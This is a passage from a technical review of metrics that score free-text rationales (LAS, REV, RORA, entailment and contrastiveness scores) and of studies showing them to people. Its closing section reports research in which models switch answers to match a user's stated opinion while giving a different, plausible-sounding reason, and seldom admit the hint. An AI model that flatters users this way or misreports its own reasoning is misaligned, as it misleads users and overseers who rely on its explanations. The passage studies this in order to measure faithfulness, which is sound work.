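The basic accuracy difference already corrects for answers that a simulator can guess from the question. Hase and colleagues also correct for leaks by comparing each rationale only with others that leak to the same degree.

The simulator makes three predictions for each question: from the question x, from the rationale e, and from both. Write 1[ŷ | ...] for a value that is 1 if the simulator predicts the task model's answer ŷ from the listed inputs and 0 if it doesn't. Then

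k = 1[ŷ | e]

d = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

Here k marks a rationale as leaking if the simulator needs nothing else to predict the answer, and d is the gain from reading the rationale. The measure averages d within each group, then takes the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ (average d where k = 0 + average d where k = 1)

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak:

| Group | Rationales | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
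| Leaking | 80 | 0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | −0.10 |
| Plain average | 100 | 0.22 |
| LAS | | 0.10 |

The plain average is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22, which is positive even though the non-leaking rationales did more harm than good. LAS gives the groups equal weight, so each non-leaking rationale counts four times as much as each leaking one.

LAS doesn't lower an individual rationale's score for leaking the answer. The rationale that described a tired marathon runner as "likely to be exhausted" counts as leaking, but its gain is still 1. A simulator that can predict the answer from the rationale alone will rarely get it wrong when the question is added. The leaking group's gain is therefore close to the share of its questions that the simulator couldn't answer without the rationale, which mostly reflects how hard those questions were.

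Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare human explanations with those of four T5-based systems. This table shows simulator accuracy with the question and explanation, then LAS in percentage points:

| Source of explanations | Caption pairs: accuracy | Caption pairs: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| One model that answers and explains its answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
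| One model that explains without using its answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per option | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |
| Separate explainer, no answer given | 93.87 | 0.55 | 82.21 | 3.76 |

On CommonsenseQA, the explanations with the highest simulator accuracy had a LAS slightly below zero. On the caption pairs, explanations with 99.97% accuracy had a LAS of only 4.34, about the same as human explanations. But the 95% interval on that score is wide (±4.12), because when nearly every explanation leaks, the few that don't leak determine half the score. The same system's interval on another part of the data was ±8.59.

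The scores also depend on the training run and the simulator. The −15.83 in the table became −5.55 and −4.66 when the researchers retrained the models with different random seeds. Human explanations of the caption pairs scored 4.31 with T5 as the simulator and −1.09 with RoBERTa. The cutoff for leakage mattered less, since splitting the explanations into as many as 100 levels of leakage typically changed LAS by less than a point.

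If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined, because its average would require dividing by zero.

A stricter approach gives leaks no credit. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much part of one model's reasoning helps another model. In a robustness check, it removes the credit whenever the part shown states the correct answer. It detects these leaks with fixed text patterns in mathematics and with a language model in multiple-choice questions. Applied to ordinary rationales, this rule would give no credit to the many useful ones that also mention the answer.

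### Training explanations against a leakage penalty

Hase and colleagues describe their training with a leakage penalty, mentioned earlier, as a game between the task model and the simulator. The task model's reward for an explanation is

reward = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

Here p is the simulator's probability for the task model's answer, the subtracted term is the penalty, and α sets the balance. With α = 0.8, the value they used, a bare restatement of the answer that gives p = 1 with or without the question gets a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. An explanation that gives p = 0.9 with the question but 1/3 without it, as in a guess among three options, gets 0.72 − 0.07 = 0.65. If p with the question were only 0.8, the reward would be 0.57, which is less than for restating the answer. Real reasons therefore get a higher reward than a restatement only when p with the question is almost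 as high.

An explanation is a series of discrete word choices, and the usual gradient can't pass through them, so they tried two training methods. One method replaces each choice with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. It reduced leakage somewhat, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on the caption pairs. The other method, reinforcement learning with the reward above, was unstable. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered one system's LAS from −1.31 to −9.15.

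*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead proposes scoring an explanation by how well it helps a simulator or judge predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Its example of such an explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". Repeating the answer to one prompt would do little to help predict the answers to others, so this objective rewards leakage less. Computing the score also requires the task model's answers to those other prompts.

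### REV: what a rationale adds to a restatement

REV measures information instead of accuracy. If an evaluator assigns probability p to an answer, the surprise is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The average surprise over a dataset measures the evaluator's uncertainty, and a text carries information about the answer to the extent that it lowers this average.

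Standard information theory assumes an ideal predictor. By that standard, an encrypted rationale contains as much information as a readable one, although a model without the key could use none of it. V-information counts only what the best model in a chosen family, V, can extract. The family might be every version of T5 Large that fine-tuning could produce. The remaining uncertainty about an answer Y, given a text B, is

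H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −ln f[b](y) over all models f in V

where f[b](y) is the probability that f gives to answer y after reading b. Conditional V-information is the further drop in uncertainty when the model also reads the rationale R:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

Chen and colleagues use the vacuous rationale as B, so the difference should contain only what the rationale adds to a restatement. They fine-tune two evaluators on human rationales and correct answers. One, g′, reads only the vacuous rationale b, and the other, g, also reads the rationale r. The score for one rationale is

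REV = ln g[r, b](y) − ln g′[b](y)

If the rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If the probability stays the same, REV is 0. If it falls to 0.1, REV is −1.61, which suggests that the rationale supports something else.

g′ can be uncertain even when b contains the answer, because neither evaluator receives the question as a separate input. Given "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", g′ has to infer which part of the sentence is the answer.

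Chen and colleagues compared REV with human ratings of rationales for 230 ECQA questions. People rated human-written rationales highest, followed by those from a model that was given the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. REV ranked the four in the same order. LAS reversed the last two, and so did RQ, a measure introduced by Wiegreffe and colleagues of how much rationales improve accuracy on gold answers.

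REV was fairly good at giving low scores to sentences that mention the answer without explaining it. For 250 questions, Chen and colleagues took sentences about the answer from a database of general facts, and these averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human rationales. For a question about how dogs communicate, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37, although it contains the correct answer, "bark".

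Jiang and colleagues object that REV works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the answer. On a true/false question, the vacuous rationale is a plain statement for "True" and presumably a negated one for "False". An evaluator can infer the answer from this difference, so a good rationale has almost no uncertainty left to remove.

This may partly explain REV's low scores on the caption pairs, where the human explanations averaged 0.08, compared with 0.79 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues blame the explanations, many of which just follow a template such as "A implies B". But the vacuous rationales also state the relation between the captions, so even a good explanation might have scored low.

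The other objection is that REV's evaluators aren't given the question, though people have it when they judge a rationale. A rationale that only repeats the question can therefore score high, probably because it reveals which part of b is the answer. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, restating the question scored 0.436. They don't name the dataset for that figure, but human rationales in ECQA scored only 0.284 in their main results.

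### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore leaks

Jiang and colleagues treat a rationale as a mixture of leaked answer and other content. They want the information that the other content gives someone who already has the question:

S(R) = I_V(R without its leaks → Y | X)

Leaks and reasons often share a sentence, so RORA doesn't try to cut them apart. It teaches an evaluator to disregard the leaks, in four steps:

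1. Train a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaks. The model is deliberately weak, because a weak model can't follow reasoning and has to rely on shortcuts.
2. Remove those words and have a T5 model fill the gaps once for every possible answer. The correct answer attached to the question stays the same.
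3. Train an evaluator on all the rewritten versions, with a penalty for relying on words that change between them.
4. Compare that evaluator's probability for the correct answer with the probability from a model that reads only the question.

Suppose a rationale ends with "The answer is True". After rewriting, all rationales in one dataset should end with "True" and all those in the other with "False", whatever the correct answer is. The ending then no longer helps predict the correct answer within either dataset. This is why rewriting works better than the masked copies discussed earlier, where any visible leak still pointed to the correct answer.

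The penalty comes from a method called invariant risk minimization. For each rewritten dataset, the training loss is

loss + λ × (slope of the loss when the evaluator's outputs are scaled up or down)²

The slope is measured at the outputs' current scale. If scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss on one version, the evaluator is too confident or not confident enough on that version. Penalizing the slope pushes the evaluator toward a rule that suits every version at once. Jiang and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 10.

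The final score uses the original, unedited rationales:

RORA = average of ln p(y | x, r) − ln p(y | x)

The first probability comes from the trained evaluator and the second from the question-only model. If a rationale raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.6, it scores ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18.

### The synthetic leaky-rationale test

To compare these measures, Jiang and colleagues took human-written reasons for true/false questions in StrategyQA and made three other texts for each question: the same reasons with the answer added, a vacuous rationale, and the bare answer. A good measure should give the reasons similar scores with and without the answer, and both should score well above the vacuous rationale and the bare answer.

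| Measure | Reasons | Reasons + answer | Vacuous | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with a larger evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without leak handling | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The scales differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. Only the two full versions of RORA pass. Without its leak handling, the same kind of evaluator gives the bare answer 0.673, close to the 0.693 that a text would score for moving a reader from even odds to certainty. LAS gives vacuous rationales more than five times the score of real reasons, and it is undefined for the texts with an added answer because they all leak. REV gives the human reasons its lowest score, as expected from the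 objection to its baseline.

The test somewhat favors RORA because each bare answer uses the same short formula, which a small model can easily learn to detect, whereas ordinary rationales leak in many ways. RORA's scores also depend on its settings. When the detection threshold was too high, vacuous rationales kept much of their score, and when λ exceeded about 100, the scores for all the texts fell toward zero.

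On ECQA, where the answers differ from question to question, REV does much better:

| Measure | Reasons | Reasons + answer | Vacuous | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |

REV is arguably the best of these four methods. It gives vacuous rationales about 5% of the score it gives human ones, compared with 25% under RORA, while LAS gives its highest score to the bare answer. The vacuous sentence doesn't show which of its words is the answer, so REV's baseline leaves the uncertainty about the answer that the method needs.

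Jiang and colleagues also had people rate rationales that four language models had written for 229 StrategyQA questions. A rationale got −1 if it didn't support the answer, and otherwise 0 to 3 depending on how much it added. Across individual rationales, these ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with RORA, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings, and 0.05 with REV. REV's baseline fails on StrategyQA, so the gap between the two metrics might be smaller on ECQA.

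RORA ranked the four models in the same order as people did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. RQ and the version of RORA without leak handling produced the same ranking, though both fail the synthetic test. Better models probably write rationales that are both more informative and more predictive, so matching the human ranking doesn't show that a measure resists leaks.

### FRAME's tests of simulator-based measures

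Chan and colleagues designed FRAME to test a different property, whether a measure detects that a rationale and an answer agree. They require that the bare answer score highest, that its score change when its meaning changes but not when only its wording does, and that its score not depend on the task model's accuracy.

They found that ordinary simulators do poorly on the last requirement because of what they learned in pretraining, the training on large amounts of text that comes before any particular task. On the caption pairs, supplying the answer raised a pretrained simulator's accuracy by only 9 points, presumably because it could already predict most answers from the question. A simulator without pretraining gained 55 points. The pretrained simulator's gain also differed by 33 points between questions the task model got right and those it got wrong, compared with 2 points for the simulator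 without pretraining.

To simulate a lack of pretraining in human participants, Chan and colleagues replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Five people then predicted answers to 50 commonsense questions. Supplying the answer raised their accuracy by 72 points on coded questions and 52 on ordinary questions.

Removing pretraining isn't a clear improvement. On the commonsense questions, measures that used simulators trained on gold answers responded more strongly when the answer in the rationale changed. A simulator that can't read ordinary English is also an odd substitute for a reader. Chan and colleagues left leakage controls out of their study and didn't test REV or RORA. Both would presumably fail the first requirement, since they are designed to give a bare answer little credit.

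### How these measures compare with masking and entailment

| | Masked entailment | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train | None | A simulator for each task model | Two evaluators | A leak detector, a rewriter and two evaluators |
| Score for one rationale | 0 to 1 | −1, 0 or 1, uncorrected for leakage | Any number | Any number |
| Paraphrased leaks | Usually remain | Count as leaks if the simulator can use them | Earn little if they only restate the answer | Lose credit if similar wording recurs in the dataset |
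| Open-ended answers | Suitable | Need an exact match | Possible in principle | Impractical, because each possible answer needs a rewrite |

The entailment score is much easier to use. REV needs good human rationales for training, and Chen and colleagues warn that poor ones weaken the measure. RORA has to be retrained for each source of rationales, although its question-only model can be reused. A prompted language model could replace the trained simulator in LAS, as in Hong and Roth's experiments, but the leakage correction would still apply only to groups.

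REV's values also depend heavily on the evaluator. Human rationales in ECQA averaged 0.79 when Chen and colleagues used T5 Large and 0.28 when Jiang and colleagues used the smaller T5-base. The entailment score avoids some of this variation if everyone uses the same public verifier and masking rules.

The trained measures have the clearest advantage in handling paraphrase. A simulator can recognize "exhausted" as a clue to "exhaustion" without a rule about word forms. RORA is less reliable for rare wording, because it averages each word's influence over the whole dataset. It should detect "yes" as a substitute for "True" when it appears in hundreds of rationales, but it could miss a description that gives away the answer to just one question.

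He and colleagues compare their new measures with a score they label "REV", but this is only the GPT-4o check described earlier, which gives a 1 if any part of the rationale adds to the hypothesis. All five LLaVA rationales for which they print this score, including the noon rationale, got 1.00. A yes/no check like this needs no training, but it can't rank rationales by how much they add.

### Applying the synthetic test to the entailment score

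He and colleagues don't report a synthetic leaky-rationale test of their entailment score. They tested it only against whether the task model's answers were correct. Running the test would be cheap, because the verifier needs no further training:

1. Choose questions that have human reasons, and convert each question and answer into a hypothesis.
2. For each question, prepare the four texts that Jiang and colleagues used. Add a fifth that combines the reasons with a paraphrase of the answer, and a sixth that only restates the question.
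3. Score every text with and without masking.
4. Compare the texts question by question as well as on average.

Masking passes the test if adding the answer hardly changes the score for the reasons, and if the reasons usually score well above the vacuous rationale and the bare answer. The unmasked scores would show how much of this result is due to masking. The restated question would check for REV's weakness, and the fifth text would show how much a rationale can gain by paraphrasing the answer.

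StrategyQA would be a poor choice because a masked vacuous rationale for a true/false question is usually identical to the hypothesis. ECQA is more suitable, but Sanyal and colleagues trained the verifier on both datasets, including their explanations. Using questions from ECQA's test set would reduce the overlap with the training data. A better check would add a dataset outside the verifier's four training sets, such as QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another and supplies a relevant fact with each question. Chen and colleagues used its 784 test questions for REV. Scoring six texts per question, each with and without masking, would take 9,408 passes through the verifier.

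## Does the score separate right answers from wrong ones?

To find out whether the entailment score could warn people about wrong answers, He and colleagues checked whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. On average they did, but the difference was small, and the scores were a poor guide to how likely an answer was to be right.

### The test and its two measures

He and colleagues had LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o answer 500 questions from each of three datasets:

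- A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about photographs that require everyday knowledge, including those about noon and icing.
- VizWiz has open-ended questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own phone pictures.
- MMMU-Pro has the difficult academic questions with ten options each.

On the first two datasets, accuracy ranged from 56% for LLaVA on VizWiz to 91% for GPT-4o on A-OKVQA.

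The first measure of success, discriminability, is a difference between two averages:

discriminability = mean score of right answers − mean score of wrong answers

A value of 0 means the averages are the same, and a negative value means wrong answers score higher on average. Other work often measures separation differently. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses AUC, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If every right answer scored 0.60 and every wrong one 0.55, AUC would be 1, the maximum, but discriminability would be only 0.05. Discriminability is low when scores vary within a narrow range, even if they rank the answers well.

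The second measure, expected calibration error, treats each score as the probability that the answer is right. The version that He and colleagues cite, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average score|

Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins:

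| Average score | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. Right answers score about 0.67 on average and wrong ones 0.53, so discriminability is 0.14.

A low calibration error doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model looks well calibrated if it gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though that confidence is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

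### The results

He and colleagues compared the entailment score with two other existing measures. One is the informativeness check described earlier, which they label "REV". The other, commonsense plausibility, comes from a model that estimates whether a statement fits with common sense. They also tested their own two measures. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual details that a model can confirm in the picture, and contrastiveness compares the support for the model's answer with the support for all the candidates. The first four columns give discriminability:

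| Measure | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Average | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment score | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.254 |
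| Visual fidelity × contrastiveness | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.234 |

The entailment score separates right from wrong answers much better than the other two existing measures, and almost as well as visual fidelity. Its discriminability varies a good deal by model:

| Dataset | LLaVA | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.106 | 0.247 | 0.098 |
| VizWiz | 0.088 | 0.158 | −0.130 |
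| MMMU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.195 | 0.079 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except GPT-4o's on A-OKVQA and LLaVA's on MMMU-Pro. GPT-4o got only 45 of the A-OKVQA questions wrong, so its average score for wrong answers is imprecise.

He and colleagues write that their new measures, visual fidelity and contrastiveness, "almost always" did better than the existing ones. This overstates their advantage over the entailment score. Each had higher discriminability than the entailment score in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and their product did better in seven. In the other two, Qwen on VizWiz and Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the entailment score beat every other measure, including the combined ones.

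Calibration is a clearer weakness. For Qwen on A-OKVQA, the entailment score had a calibration error of 0.219. Informativeness had an error of 0.152 and a discriminability of 0.000, the same figures it would have if it gave every explanation a 1, because Qwen got 15.2% of those questions wrong. A constant score of 1 would have been better calibrated than the entailment score.

For LLaVA, He and colleagues also tested the probability the model assigned to the first token of its answer, which can be computed without an explanation. On A-OKVQA, this probability had a discriminability of 0.252 and a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.106 and 0.288 for the entailment score. On MMMU-Pro, the two measures were about equally poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the first-token probability was still better calibrated. When first-token probabilities are available, they are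 probably worth trying first.

### Good rationales for wrong answers

Weak separation between right and wrong answers doesn't refute the entailment score as a measure of simulatability, because a good rationale for a wrong answer should make that wrong answer predictable. If a task model explained all its answers perfectly, every rationale would score close to 1. Discriminability would then be about 0, and the calibration error would be close to the model's error rate.

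The same is true of faithfulness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can be wrong while its explanation accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the error.

Strong separation also does not show that the score measures simulatability. Right answers might score higher because models argue less coherently when they are wrong, but the verifier's prior beliefs might also explain the difference, especially on MMMU-Pro.

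A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know if the rationale's claims are true. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, short passages with questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" A program checked separately whether each explanation matched the passage and whether it supported the model's answer.

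When the model answered first, 95.2% of its explanations supported its answers, but only 51.6% were true to the passage. Ye and Durrett found that whether an explanation was true to the passage matched whether the answer was right 89.6% of the time. Whether it supported the answer matched only 57.2% of the time, barely more than the 54.8% from assuming that every answer was right, because nearly all the explanations supported their answers.

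The order of generation mattered. When the model explained first, only 64.8% of its explanations supported the answers that followed. Support matched correctness 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than the explanations' truth did (66.5%). The entailment score may therefore be more useful for detecting errors when a model's reasoning often fails to lead to its answer, which is rarer when the model answers first.

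Visual fidelity applies the truth check to pictures. GPT-4o turns the visual details in an explanation into yes/no questions, then answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The noon explanation got 0.50, partly because the shadows didn't show the sun at its peak. But an explanation can describe a picture accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which visual fidelity doesn't measure.

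### Why GPT-4o's wrong answers scored higher

On VizWiz, GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 0.130 higher on average than its right ones. He and colleagues mostly blame the dataset's narrow reference answers. "Downtown Toronto" counted as wrong because the references were phrases like "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers". The words "Set up windows" were on the screen, but that answer counted as wrong because the references named the product, Windows 7 Home Premium.

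To see how common this was, an expert checked 20 supposedly wrong answers from each model, all with visual fidelity above 0.9. The expert judged 12 of GPT-4o's answers valid, compared with 5 of Qwen's and 3 of LLaVA's. GPT-4o's 60% rate probably doesn't apply to all 80 of its supposed errors, since explanations that match the picture are more likely to come with valid answers.

Wrong labels alone don't explain a negative value. If the dataset had rejected valid answers at random, the difference would have shrunk toward 0 without changing sign. For wrong answers to score higher, the rejected answers must have had unusually strong rationales. That is plausible for GPT-4o, whose specific answers often came with specific evidence, such as the bank logo in Toronto. Masking may also have lowered the scores of right answers to questions about colors and printed text, where it deletes the evidence.

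Without this one result, the entailment score's average discriminability rises from 0.100 to 0.129, which is above visual fidelity (0.116) but still below contrastiveness (0.146).

### Dividing by the support for every answer

Contrastiveness is the entailment probability of the model's answer divided by the total for all the candidates, with every candidate answer masked. For the noon rationale, the model's answer got 0.98 and "afternoon", the correct answer, got 0.72. The total for all the candidates is about 1.72, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57. The rationale lowers the score by not ruling out the afternoon.

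The ratio can also raise a score. The score for "icing" rose from 0.391 to 0.996 because the rationale gave icing moderate support and the other options almost none. If masking the other options made no difference to the rationale, butter, mayo and ice cream had a combined probability of less than 0.002.

This table gives the scores for all five LLaVA explanations discussed so far. The last column multiplies the two before it:

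| Answer | Correct? | Entailment score | Contrastiveness | Visual fidelity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Yes | 0.391 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| Pink | Yes | 0.025 | 0.073 | 1.00 | 0.073 |
| Noon | No | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Empty | No | 0.964 | 0.393 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Spices | No | 0.999 | 0.555 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The entailment score ranks all three wrong answers above both right ones. He et al. presumably chose these examples to illustrate the problem, since LLaVA's right answers score higher on average than its wrong ones. The product correctly ranks icing first but still ranks pink last, because masking removed the evidence for pink and the verifier gave the other colors higher probabilities.

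Contrastiveness has a natural advantage in calibration. If a rationale supports four options equally, each gets a score of 0.25, which is also the chance of guessing correctly. The entailment score has no such reference point.

But contrastiveness is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how strongly a rationale supports any option. If the verifier gave one option a probability of 0.04 and three others 0.001 each, the contrastiveness would be 0.93, even though every option scored as unsupported.

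### When there are no options

Measuring contrastiveness requires alternative answers. VizWiz has none, so GPT-4o generated them with the help of the correct answer. An assistant answering a new question wouldn't have the correct answer and would have to find alternatives another way.

The generated alternatives can also leave out the correct answer, which is the most important comparison. The bottle that LLaVA said contained spices actually held bacon bits, which wasn't among the options. The noon score fell because the correct answer was among the candidates and had strong support. When the correct answer is missing, the ratio can't fall for that reason, which may partly explain why contrastiveness had an average discriminability of −0.001 on VizWiz.

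He and colleagues tested their generated options on A-OKVQA by using them in place of the original ones:

| Model | Entailment score | Contrastiveness, original options | Contrastiveness, generated options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.106 | 0.243 | 0.112 |
| Qwen | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | 0.098 | 0.248 | 0.111 |

With generated options, contrastiveness has an average discriminability of 0.127, less than the entailment score's 0.150. The advantage of contrastiveness on this dataset therefore depended on having good alternatives.

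The generated options were often too close to the correct answer. For a question about a coating, the correct answer was "frosting", and the original alternatives were polish, paint and varnish. GPT-4o replaced these with buttercream, whipped cream and glaze. A good description of frosting also supports buttercream, so contrastiveness falls even though the answer is right.

Two experts' ratings of 100 explanations give some support to both new measures. Agreement on contrastiveness was moderate, as described earlier. For visual fidelity, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the experts and about 0.50 between each expert and the automatic score.

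### Showing scores to people

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a supplementary study, He and colleagues showed people LLaVA's answers to A-OKVQA questions without the pictures, then added the explanations. Half the answers were wrong. Averaged across seven groups, the share of "unsure" responses fell from about 71% to 24% after people read the explanations. Accuracy among the remaining responses was about 59% before and 60% after.

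*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Models that judge answers have the same weakness, even when they can see the picture. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such models. Adding an ordinary explanation made the models reject wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often and right answers 10.7 points less often, with no clear change in their average ability to tell the two apart.

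The main study by He and colleagues tested whether a quality score would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each participant saw ten questions with LLaVA's answers and explanations, but no pictures. Five of the answers were right and five were wrong, though participants didn't know this. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, gaining ten cents for a right judgment and losing ten for a wrong one. Thirty people took part in each condition, giving 300 judgments per condition on each dataset.

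The most effective score on A-OKVQA was the product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness, which appeared on the screen as the AI's confidence in its explanation:

| What people saw with the explanation | Accuracy, excluding "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity × contrastiveness | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

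The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, by 15.4 points. Showing people a random number instead also reduced over-reliance by 10 points, apparently because it made them more cautious. But they rejected more right answers too, so their accuracy hardly changed. Unlike the random number, the combined score also led people to reject fewer right answers.

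These gains apply only to A-OKVQA, which had ready-made answer options. On VizWiz, He and colleagues showed participants only visual fidelity. Showing it as a number raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7%. Accuracy reached 69.1% when people instead saw a few statements about which visual details the model could and couldn't confirm. The participants, recruited online, were fluent English speakers with degrees, so the results may not carry over to the blind and low-vision people who might use such a tool.

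He and colleagues did not show anyone the plain entailment score in these studies, so the 11.1-point gain is not evidence that it helps people. Better-calibrated scores tended to help more, with calibration error accounting for about 60% of the variation in accuracy among the few scores they compared. The entailment score would probably have helped less than the combined score, because its calibration error on the study's 100 A-OKVQA questions was 0.372, compared with 0.133 for the combined score.

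That prediction is uncertain, because calibration can't be all that matters. On the same 100 questions, commonsense plausibility had the lowest calibration error of any measure, 0.075, although it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so a score that stayed near 0.5 would have looked almost perfectly calibrated without helping people decide which answers to believe.

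## What the score does not show about how the model reached its answer

Neither the entailment score nor the correctness of an answer shows how the model arrived at it. The verifier receives only the masked rationale and the sentence made from the question and answer, so a justification that the model invented after choosing its answer can score as high as a true account of the choice.

### A sound argument for a hinted answer

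Hase and Potts (2026) give a clear example in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a post by a woman who ate the last donut after her husband had said he would have it in the morning, and asked whether eating it was morally unacceptable. The model answered yes, but changed its answer to no when the user added "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?"

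The model's reasoning for "no" mentions the user's opinion but doesn't give it as a reason. The stated reason is that eating the donut without permission was minor, perhaps rude, but probably not unacceptable. This is a reasonable argument for the answer, but the model gives the opposite answer when the hint is removed.

Hase and Potts then trained the model to be open about such influences. Its new reasoning is that people would usually judge the act unacceptable, but that it will adjust its response "to align with your perspective".

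| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given for "no" | Eating the donut was minor | The user thinks the answer is no |
| Support for "It was not morally unacceptable" | Fairly strong | Weak, because the moral argument points the other way |
| Answer a reader would expect without the hint | No | Yes |
| Model's answer without the hint | Yes | Yes |

Hase and Potts didn't calculate entailment scores, but a verifier would probably give the misleading first rationale the higher score. The user's opinion explains why the model answered no, but it isn't evidence that the act was acceptable. Masking leaked answers can't fix this, because the problem is in the reasons themselves.

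Models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) added users' opinions to similar moral questions and cues such as a professor's opinion to exam questions. They then asked two models to explain their answers. When the hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B cited it in 1% of the moral cases and 9% of the exam cases. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B cited it in 0% and 38%, respectively.

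A suspicious reader can't reliably tell how the model reached its answer either. Karvonen and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to explain the moral answers from the transcripts. It attributed every answer to the user's opinion, including the half that the opinion hadn't changed.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

The donut rationale implied that the model's answer would stay the same without the hint. The answer changed when the hint was removed, which showed that the rationale misrepresented how the model reached its answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general test of free-text explanations, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Observers read an explanation of one answer, then predict the model's answers to other questions.

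In the paper's main example, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork and a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. The explanation supports the first answer well, but it describes a rule that GPT-4 didn't follow.

The test has four steps:

1. The task model answers a question and explains its answer.
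2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. Observers judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together entail an answer to each new question. They set aside the questions for which they don't.
4. The task model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the observers' predictions.

Step 3 uses entailment only to make a prediction, and step 4 checks that prediction against the model's behavior. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks. An observer should predict that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, even though that is absurd, because the aim is to predict the model. Observers use their own knowledge only for facts the explanation leaves out, such as that pigs are omnivores.

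Chen and colleagues define two measures over the questions that remain after step 3:

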